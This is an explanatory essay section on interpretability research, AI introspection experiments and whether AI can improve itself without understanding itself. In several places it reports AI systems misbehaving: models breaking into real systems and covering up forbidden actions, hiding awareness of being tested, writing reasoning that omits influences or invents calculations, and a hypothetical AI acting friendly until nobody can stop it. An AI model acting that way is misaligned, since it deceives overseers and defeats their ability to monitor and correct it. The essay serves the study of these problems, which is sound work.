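Models from different companies also tend to fail on the same questions. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version but made few mistakes on the other three. People can often correct one another's errors because they make different ones, but AI models may be less able to do so if they share so much of their training data and design that they all misread the same picture.

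## Experiments on reading AI systems and on their reports about themselves

Benchmarks can show that a model misreads pictures, but not what goes wrong inside it. Researchers studying this have an advantage over neuroscientists because they can read every weight in a model and record every number it calculates.

By themselves, though, the weights explain very little. Suppose unit 5,112 in one layer feeds unit 88 in the next with a weight of 0.37. Then whatever makes unit 5,112 active also makes unit 88 a bit more active. That is only informative to someone who knows what the two units respond to, which depends on thousands of other weights. There are also far too many weights to read. At one per second, a network with 100 billion weights would take about 3,200 years.

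### Features and superposition

Interpretability researchers look for patterns in a model's internal activity that a person could name, such as one for Texas or one for words that rhyme with "grab it". They call these patterns features. Early results seemed to rule out the simplest possibility, that each feature is a single neuron. For example, one neuron in an image-recognition network responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars.

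The leading explanation was superposition. A network may need to keep track of more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept by a pattern across several neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts:

cat = (1, 0)

car = (−0.5, 0.87)

castle = (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a cat, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in the cat pattern and adds the results. If a picture contains only a cat, the cat check gives 1 and the other two give −0.5, which the network can treat as zero. A cat and a car together produce activity of (0.5, 0.87), so the cat and car checks each give about 0.5 and the castle check gives −1. If all three appear, their patterns cancel out and the network detects none of them. Superposition therefore works well for concepts that rarely occur together. But it makes single neurons hard to interpret, as with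 the first neuron in this example, which is involved in all three concepts.

### Tracing an answer through a model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the mixed concepts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small LLM from Anthropic. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of Haiku's neurons with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They labelled features by reading text that activated them, then traced which features activated which others on the way to an answer.

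Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The tracing suggested that it does more than recall a memorised answer. Features for Dallas appear to activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin also seems to operate. The researchers tested this explanation by changing the activity in Haiku itself.

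| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The Texas features weaken, and Haiku names other state capitals |
| Suppress the features that lead it to name a capital | Haiku gives an answer that isn't a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with California ones | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |

They had chosen the labels before making the changes, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results. The method can also produce results that its users didn't expect. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Haiku plans ahead when it writes rhyming verse, though the researchers had expected to show that it writes one word at a time without planning. They found features for "rabbit" before Haiku had begun the line that ends with it. When they suppressed those features, Haiku wrote a different line, ending in "habit".

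These examples are the successes, but Lindsey and colleagues found the method satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it revealed only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. The second network doesn't match Haiku perfectly, and it doesn't replace the parts that move information from one word to another. Anthropic says a person needs a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of only tens of words.

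Researchers can also easily find convincing patterns that mean nothing. In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people and, using the standard analysis of the time, found brain activity related to the people's emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that interpretability has the same problem, because many of its methods, including some that test causes as well as some that look for correlations, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. An explanation is therefore more convincing if it predicts something specific that a rival explanation doesn't, as the Texas explanation did with "Sacramento".

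### Whether single neurons have clear meanings

Some researchers now think the field gave up on single neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that most neurons have a clear meaning. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition, including a circuit in which an image network seemed to store information about cars in neurons for dogs. On a second look, nothing in the network retrieved that information.

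Most of the early evidence came from an image network called InceptionV1, in which almost no neuron in the last layer made sense. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design, made worse by weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions used broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, instead of packing unrelated concepts together, which is what superposition predicts.

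Language models also look much clearer than they used to. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates that, if positive and negative activity are counted separately, about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function and another 7% or so have two related ones. Many apparent mixtures of concepts turn out to be one concept that grew in stages. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

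Cammarata admits that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how much weight to give weak activity. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more objective tests on another open model. One AI system described what each neuron does, and a second used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The second system was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy comparison. A harder test was to switch off a neuron and replace it with a simulation based only on its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could have repaired. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do mix unrelated concepts.

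Researchers at other organisations have also returned to studying neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations built from neurons need no more parts than explanations built from learned features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron responds to two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases.

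They used a tool called the J-lens to see what a neuron adds. It averages an internal pattern's effects over many positions in text to estimate which words the pattern pushes the model towards. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add a lot of noise to this average, and describe an improved version of the tool that mostly ignores them. So the 1% figure could change as the tool improves.

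In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than programs trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem to hide that knowledge instead of removing it.

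All this is good evidence that the older view exaggerated how tangled networks are. But clear parts don't necessarily add up to a short explanation. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activity in their model and raise its loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, used the same limit on 23 models to see how many neurons each one needs for each token, which is a word or part of a word. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs is

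36 × 21.5 ÷ 37.9 ≈ 20 times as large

The number of neurons to follow for a single token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 in the largest model. Someone who could understand the role of one neuron every second would need more than three days without sleep to follow that model through one token. This fits the claim that human-equivalent AI will be complex better than it fits the claim that nobody will be able to explain it.

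Most of this work is on open models. Cammarata's 90% figure still needs an independent check, which inneratom-ai plans to attempt. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises Goodfire's work but notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether Goodfire's methods apply to those companies' unpublished designs.

### From full explanations to useful ones

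Anthropic's interpretability team no longer mainly aims to explain a model's mechanisms completely, in terms of its parts and how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) writes that this goal has proved difficult and that the team now favours research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

Some of the reasons are urgent. AI systems have broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators need to know what led to this. A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

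Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving more tractable than explaining its mechanisms in full. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one way to do it. They make two copies of the model and train them together:

1. The first copy receives a list of numbers recorded from inside the original model, and writes a description in ordinary language.
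2. The second copy receives only the description, and tries to reconstruct the numbers.
3. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

A description that leaves out important information leads to a poor reconstruction, so the descriptions become more informative during training. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used this method to find cases where the model had internally registered that it was probably being tested but hadn't mentioned it. They confirmed these findings with other methods because the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. A description could include false details that happen to help the second copy.

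Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to monitor its models, though Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard. They can show investigators what a model was representing at a given moment, but not how it arrived at that representation. Smith and colleagues' *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. Both teams have decided that full explanation is too slow to rely on while models are improving so quickly, though neither has shown that it is impossible.

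### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Outsiders can sometimes explain how a model works better than the model's own answers do. Anthropic's researchers found an example when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. It had never received instructions for doing this, so it developed a method during training.

Two processes run in parallel. One estimates the answer's approximate size, and the other works out its exact last digit. Neither is enough alone, but together they can identify the answer, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in each digit. If the estimate puts the answer between 88 and 97, and the last digits of the numbers being added are 6 and 9, the answer must end in 5, so it must be 95.

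When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but learned to do them through practice at producing the answers. Nothing in its training required its explanation to match the method it used.

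The explanation resembles the plausible reasons people gave for choosing a pair of stockings. It may also partly reflect a misunderstanding of the question, because people who ask how someone got 95 often want to see why the answer is right, and carrying the 1 shows that. But it is false as a description of what happened inside the model. People can't say how they got an answer either when they simply remember it, as they do with seven times six.

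### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. These written steps are often part of the calculation, like a person's working notes, because later words depend on them. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the square root of 0.64, its written steps included the square root of 64, and the researchers found features for that intermediate result inside the model.

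Claude can also invent the steps it writes. When researchers asked it for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate, it sometimes claimed to have done the calculation when they could find no trace of one. If they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that would lead there.

Experiments that use only a model's answers give similar results. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, including when it was wrong, but almost never mentioned the pattern in their explanations. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and selected the cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

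These experiments show that the written reasoning often leaves out something that affected the answer, but not that the rest is false. A hint can change an answer without requiring any reasoning, whereas a model may be unable to solve a long problem without writing down the real steps. Researchers therefore worry about models that can do more reasoning without writing it down.

### Inserting a concept

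It is hard to tell from conversation whether a model can introspect, because it has read countless descriptions of introspection and can imitate them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first released in October 2025, gets around this by putting a known concept into the model's activity and checking whether the model can report it. For "bread", the procedure is as follows:

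1. Record the model's internal activity when someone asks it, "Tell me about bread." The activity is a long list of numbers.
2. Subtract the average activity for the same request about other words. What remains is a pattern that represents bread in particular.
3. Tell the model that researchers may insert thoughts into its network, and ask whether it notices one and what it is about.
4. While it answers, add the pattern to its activity at one layer:

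new activity = old activity + strength × bread pattern

An answer counts as a success only if it is coherent, reports an inserted thought, names the right concept, and reports the thought before mentioning the concept. The last condition is important because a model that had already mentioned bread for no reason could infer from its own words that something was wrong, as an outsider could.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the experiment, succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey inserted the concept at the best strength and in the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". In 100 trials with nothing inserted, it never claimed to notice anything. Its true false-alarm rate is therefore probably below 3%, since a model with a 3% rate would complete 100 trials without a false alarm only about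 5% of the time.

Most trials failed. The model usually didn't detect a pattern that was too weak, and when the pattern was too strong, the concept dominated its answer or the answer made no sense. Sometimes the model denied detecting anything even though the concept plainly affected its answer. After Lindsey inserted the concept "ocean", it reported no inserted thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

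Lindsey checked some simpler explanations. Inserting a concept might just make the model more likely to say yes to any question, but this didn't happen when the question was about something else. The model might also claim to notice a thought because that lets it talk about the thought. In a version of the experiment where it could talk about a concept of its choice even if it noticed nothing, the success rate was still 18%.

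Detecting an inserted pattern and identifying it seem to be partly separate. When Lindsey inserted random patterns that were several times stronger, the model still detected something in 9 of 100 trials, but the words it gave, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", were probably guesses. Even in successful trials, Lindsey could confirm only that the model had detected the concept and named it. The model may have made up its remarks about how the thought felt.

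In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's own answer and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. But when he also added the model's internal pattern for that word to its activity from before the word appeared, it often accepted the word as intentional. People who defended a face they hadn't chosen made a similar mistake, but this result shows more specifically that the model's answer depended on its earlier internal activity as well as on the text.

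### Replications and objections

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with a variety of prompts. They also found a moderate rate of success and no false alarms, and showed that the result doesn't come from one simple side effect of adding the pattern. The ability was strongest in models that had been trained further to act as assistants. Lindsey had similarly found that models without this training gave too many false alarms for their answers to be useful. So learning to predict text doesn't seem to be enough to make a model good at this task.

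Models may also detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, a model denied that anyone had inserted a concept. Its middle layers carried a clear signal that someone had, but the signal faded in the last few layers before the output. Giving the model accurate information about how AI introspection might work raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The information in its answers about which of nine concepts the researchers had inserted also rose, from 0.62 to 1.05 bits, which is about a third of the 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) that a perfect answer would give.

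A commenter on *emergent introspective awareness in large language models*, a LessWrong page about Lindsey's paper, objects that the paper confuses introspection with detecting an outside signal. The objection is partly right, because a model that can detect a foreign pattern may not be able to report the ordinary causes of its answers. Lindsey accepts that the mechanism may be shallow and specialised, and that the experimental situation is unlike anything models normally face. But a model that names the right concept is doing more than detecting a pattern, since it needs some access, even if narrow, to what the pattern represents.

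Other researchers have set a stricter standard, requiring a model to know something about itself that an outsider couldn't find out as easily. In 2025, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald applied this test to what 21 open models knew about language. They measured the probability a model assigned to each of two sentences, and separately asked it which was more grammatical. If the model could consult its own knowledge directly, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they matched a similar model's. They didn't, and Song and colleagues concluded that the models had no privileged access to their knowledge of language.

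People passed a version of this test when they described their choices of home more accurately than observers could. The models' result is consistent with the concept-injection experiments, because the two studies tested different things. Song and colleagues tested everyday knowledge of language in models weaker than the best Claude models. Lindsey tested whether models could detect large, unnatural disturbances, and even the best models missed most of them. Together, the results suggest that the models could detect their internal states in a few narrow ways but had no general ability to see how they work.

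### Training models to report on themselves

Ordinary training does little to reward a model for describing itself accurately, so researchers have tried rewarding accurate descriptions. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion weights, small by current standards, that learned to report inserted concepts. It also correctly reported concepts not used in that training, such as a volcano, which it couldn't have done by merely memorising which answer went with each pattern.

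Training can also improve a model's reports about how it makes decisions. In *Self-Interpretability*, researchers trained models to choose between options such as homes by giving each feature a particular weight, without stating the weights. The models could then describe these weights fairly accurately, and training them to describe some of the weights made them better at describing others. This is close to the test that people did well on, although the researchers had only just trained the weights into the models.

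Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to explain their own computations, such as what a feature represents or which words in a prompt affected the answer. They used the results of existing interpretability methods as the correct answers. Models generally learned to explain themselves better than they learned to explain other models, including less capable ones. This is some evidence of the privileged access that Song and colleagues failed to find in models without such training.

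But training like this requires knowing the correct answers. Researchers know which concept they inserted and which weights they trained into a model, but they usually don't know why the model gave a particular piece of advice. If they use interpretability methods to supply the answers, the model will learn any mistakes in them. It might also learn to give answers that merely sound right to the people or programs that grade it. Better methods for reading models from the outside should therefore lead to better self-reports, and researchers will need to check the reports against those methods for some time.

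### AI and the brain compared

An AI model is much easier to study than a brain of similar ability would be. A researcher could restore the exact state the model was in before it made a choice, change the order of the options and run it again, which nobody could do with the shoppers who chose stockings. The researcher could repeat this a thousand times without the model remembering, record all of its activity each time, and change one feature while leaving the rest alone. Brain scans and injuries give much cruder evidence about how people's brains work.

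Researchers can have full access to a system and still not understand it. Neuroscientists' methods failed to explain a simple microprocessor even with a complete record of its activity. In AI models, the methods that work on short prompts are hard to extend to the long chains of reasoning that the best models now produce. Results about brains accumulate because brains have stayed much the same for thousands of years, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months. Most people also can't look inside the leading models, because the companies keep the weights secret.

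Even so, today's AI is probably less opaque to researchers than the human brain. Researchers can trace how a model works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, and check their explanation by changing a single step. Nobody can do this for a thought in a human brain. However, nobody can explain most of what AI models do either.

AI models currently seem to know less about themselves than people do. People can usually report what they are thinking about, while the best model in Lindsey's experiments missed four out of five inserted concepts. The comparison is rough, because nobody can insert a concept into a person's brain so precisely, and the models in that experiment are more than a year old. A model's self-knowledge is also easier to improve than a person's, because researchers can check the model's reports against a full record of its activity and train it to make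 better ones. They can't correct people's reports about their own brains in this way.

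## Whether a system must understand itself to improve itself

Some people infer from the opacity of AI systems that a human-equivalent AI couldn't make itself more capable. Someone who moves a gear in a watch without knowing what it does is more likely to break the watch than to improve it.

### DNA, brain surgery and knobs

*The first AI probably won't be very smart*, a 2014 LessWrong post, compares an AI's source code to human DNA. People can read their own genetic code, but nobody has used it to redesign themselves and become ever more intelligent. An AI that could read its own source code might be just as unable to do this.

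Cegłowski argued that he can't find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat the procedure until he is the greatest neurosurgeon who ever lived, because brains are too interconnected to have such a part. He suspected that AI systems are similarly interconnected. He added that neural networks are fairly opaque after training, so there is no place to tweak them "short of retraining on even more data".

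The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued against runaway self-improvement in a 2021 New Yorker essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, summarises his view that the idea looks less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions. One assumption is that minds have "intelligence knobs", settings that would make the whole mind more intelligent if turned up. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a reply to Chiang, argues that many small steps can add up. A hundred improvements of 1% each multiply to 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 times the original, but this only helps if someone can keep finding improvements.

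### Changing a system without reading it

Commenters on the LessWrong post found several differences between DNA and software. One wrote that DNA is the code for "the robot that builds your brain", not the brain's source code. People also can't rewrite an adult brain, and the commenter thought being able to write mattered more than being able to read.

Another commenter pointed to the time it takes to test a change. It would take years to find out whether altering a few letters of DNA had produced a more intelligent person. If each test took 20 years, a researcher who waited for each result could run five in a century, whereas a program that takes five minutes to test can be tested 288 times a day. Someone who can test that quickly needs much less understanding, because a wrong guess wastes only five minutes. Farmers bred sweeter apples for centuries before anyone knew about genes, because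 they could taste which apples were sweeter.

*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, published in 2017 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, accepts that people can't improve themselves by repeated brain surgery. But it calls this one of the obvious ways in which people and AI might differ. Someone who discovered a better way to build neurons probably couldn't use it on their own brain. An AI that found a quicker way to do the multiplications in a neural network could change its own software, restart and run faster. It could also acquire more hardware, design better hardware, or improve how it learns.

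None of these changes requires the AI to find the weights responsible for a skill. Cegłowski's point about interconnected brains is a good reason to expect little from editing weights by hand, but he allowed an exception for retraining, which is how companies make better models. They improve the training procedure, which people can read, and run it to produce new weights that are mostly unreadable to people.

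### Methods that can be extended

A distinction Chalmers drew in 2010 explains why people are a poor guide to this question. He calls a method of making intelligent systems extendible if it can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Reproduction, the usual way of making a human-level intelligence, isn't obviously extendible because, as he notes, better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies.

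Better methods of copying a brain wouldn't obviously produce greater intelligence either, because once a copy behaves like the original, copying more accurately won't make it more intelligent. The copies might still be useful, because engineers could run them faster or have many of them work together. By contrast, Chalmers expects that if ordinary programming, machine learning or artificial evolution produced a human-level AI, people could soon improve the method and produce a better one.

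How strong the argument from opacity is depends on how people make the AI. If the first human-equivalent AI were a copied brain that nobody understood, its makers would have few ways to improve it beyond making it faster. If it came from training, as today's most capable systems do, they could change the data, the design of the network, the training procedure or the amount of computing power.

### What AI has changed in AI research

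The most detailed account of an AI company using its own models in research is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. In one test, Claude has to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while the code still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

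Claude did this by rewriting the code, running it, timing it and trying again. It changed how the computer carried out the training, so neither Claude nor anyone else had to know what the small model's weights meant. The figure of 52 depends on how inefficient the original code was, and doesn't mean Anthropic could train its real models 52 times as fast. The comparison with earlier models and a person is more informative, because they all had the same task.

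In another experiment, Claude agents looked for a better way to use a weak model to train a stronger one. Anthropic scored the result by how much of a gap it closed:

share of gap closed = (score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak model's score on its own, and the ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between floor and ceiling in a week. The agents closed 97% after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, for example, the researchers would have scored 64.6 and the agents 79.4.

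The agents designed every experiment themselves. They were changing a training method and could tell from the score which changes worked, so they didn't need to explain the trained network. However, people chose the problem and decided how to score it, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

Most of Claude's contribution is more routine. By May 2026, it was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. When an upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer asked Claude to investigate. It tried one setting at a time and found the debugging option that caused the crashes in about two hours, instead of an estimated two to three days. The fault was in the software around the networks, so nobody had to look inside a network to fix it.

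In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a way to track how much of this work AI does. According to a Chinese news report on the results, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. These figures come from Claude's own ratings of about 15,000 tasks, so they need an independent check.

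Claude is weaker at deciding what to try next. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, and asked models to suggest a next step without seeing what happened afterwards. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, that copy preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

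In all these cases, people supplied the goals and judgement, and they understood the training procedure. But they couldn't explain most of what happens inside Claude, and each generation has still been more capable than the last. This is strong evidence that improving an AI doesn't require understanding its weights, but weaker evidence that an AI could improve itself without human help.

### Effects on the pace of progress

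More code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

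The effect on research as a whole seems to be smaller still. In August 2026, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises findings published in November by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems and had access to Anthropic's internal evidence. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent more.

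This roughly agrees with what Anthropic said in August. Suppose the old rate of progress was 1, the new rate is 2, and AI accounts for 70% of the increase. Without AI, the rate would be 1.3, so AI makes progress about 1.5 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.3).

Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

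A doubling in the rate of progress doesn't by itself show that AI caused it, because progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and found that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. At that time Claude was still writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code.

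### Diminishing returns and slow experiments

Even an AI that can improve itself might soon run out of improvements. According to the LessWrong post, an AI will find the easy ideas first and the remaining ones will be harder, so self-improvement won't work like compound interest. Chalmers calls the opposite assumption the proportionality thesis: more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. He considers this the most important assumption in the case for runaway self-improvement.

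Suppose each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the one before, on some suitable scale. After 25 generations, the total gain is

1.1²⁵ ≈ 10.8 times

Now suppose that the gain halves each time, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on. However many generations follow, the total never exceeds

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21 times

Self-improvement would then end about 21% above where it started. One LessWrong commenter thought the outcome depends on whether an AI uses up easy ideas faster than its growing intelligence makes hard ideas easy, and that neither answer is obviously right. A system that understood itself perfectly could also run out of ideas, so this problem is separate from opacity.

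The parts of research that AI doesn't speed up are another limit. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes

1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. If AI made 80% of research ten times as fast, research as a whole would be about 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time at all, the whole would be only five times as fast. Anthropic has already met this problem, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

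Researchers disagree about how tight this limit is. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress by making its staff more productive would take about ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of this estimate. It takes it to mean that researchers would have to work about 40 times as fast, and guesses that five times as fast would be enough.

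Amdahl's law shows how a modest disagreement about researchers' share of the total work could produce figures this far apart. A 40-fold speed-up of researchers' work doubles the overall pace if that work makes up about 51% of the total, while a five-fold speed-up requires a share of about 63%. If the share is less than half, no speed-up of researchers' work can double the pace, because the rest alone takes more than half the original time.

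The rest includes waiting for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips. Cegłowski made a similar point about the physical world when he said that Intel's greatest chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to start making chips again. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, expect runaway self-improvement, but they roughly estimate that a 15% cap on the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay it by a year.

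Opacity could make this bottleneck worse. Trial and error works well when a test takes five minutes, but training a full-size model can take months and cost a lot of money. Researchers who understood networks better could rule out more bad ideas before testing them. So a lack of understanding may slow self-improvement, though it doesn't prevent it.

### Forecasts

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimates a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to AInauten's *Behind the Curtain*. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), he says the company sees signs that progress will speed up in the coming years. Mowshowitz thinks that naively extrapolating from METR's findings puts full self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

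Others are unconvinced. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who wrote that the big AI companies are jumping on a "hype train". Giansiracusa expects AI to keep progressing but sees no sign of a fundamental change, and says progress may or may not speed up.

Anthropic also describes a future in which progress stalls, perhaps because more data and computing power don't produce good research judgement. It thinks this is unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has levelled off yet. Anthropic has a commercial interest in people believing that its models are powerful, but METR's assessment makes it harder to dismiss the acceleration as marketing. The forecast that an AI will soon do the entire job is much less certain, because in August Claude did none of Anthropic's research with full autonomy.

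### Checking a successor

Opacity is a much more serious problem for checking a successor's goals than for making it more capable. New training code can be timed to see whether it is faster, but there is no equally simple test of how a new model will act when it has more power.

Commenters on the LessWrong post disagreed about whether an AI's behaviour would be enough to judge its goals. One suggested watching AIs while they are still too weak to resist people. If an AI that was supposed to make people happy started mass-producing smiley-face pins, people would know that something was wrong with its goals and could intervene. Another replied that an AI with that goal would foresee the intervention and act friendly until nobody could stop it. The first commenter doubted that an AI as clever as a chimpanzee could plan so far ahead. The reply was that a harmful way of pursuing the goal might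 not occur to an AI until it was intelligent enough to hide it.

Part of this worry already applies to a real model. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so, and a model that does this might behave differently when it is not being tested.

An AI that builds its own successor faces the same difficulty as its human makers. MIRI notes that one challenge is for an AI to make such changes without altering what it considers important. If it can't read the successor's weights, it has to rely on tests, and small risks build up over many generations. If each generation had a 1% chance of an undetected change in its goals, the chance of at least one such change in 50 generations would be

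1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Anthropic similarly warns that the misalignment now seen occasionally in its models could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors, until people lose control of them.

People already leave most of the checking to AI. According to IT之家, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 records of work by the company's agents each week, and people review about 50 of them. More reliable tools for reading a model's internal activity would help with this checking.

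An AI committed to its goals might refuse to build a successor it couldn't check. Anthropic suggests that a sufficiently wise model might halt development for this kind of reason. Opacity would then slow self-improvement, but only for cautious systems and companies, because reckless ones could go ahead without knowing the new system's goals.
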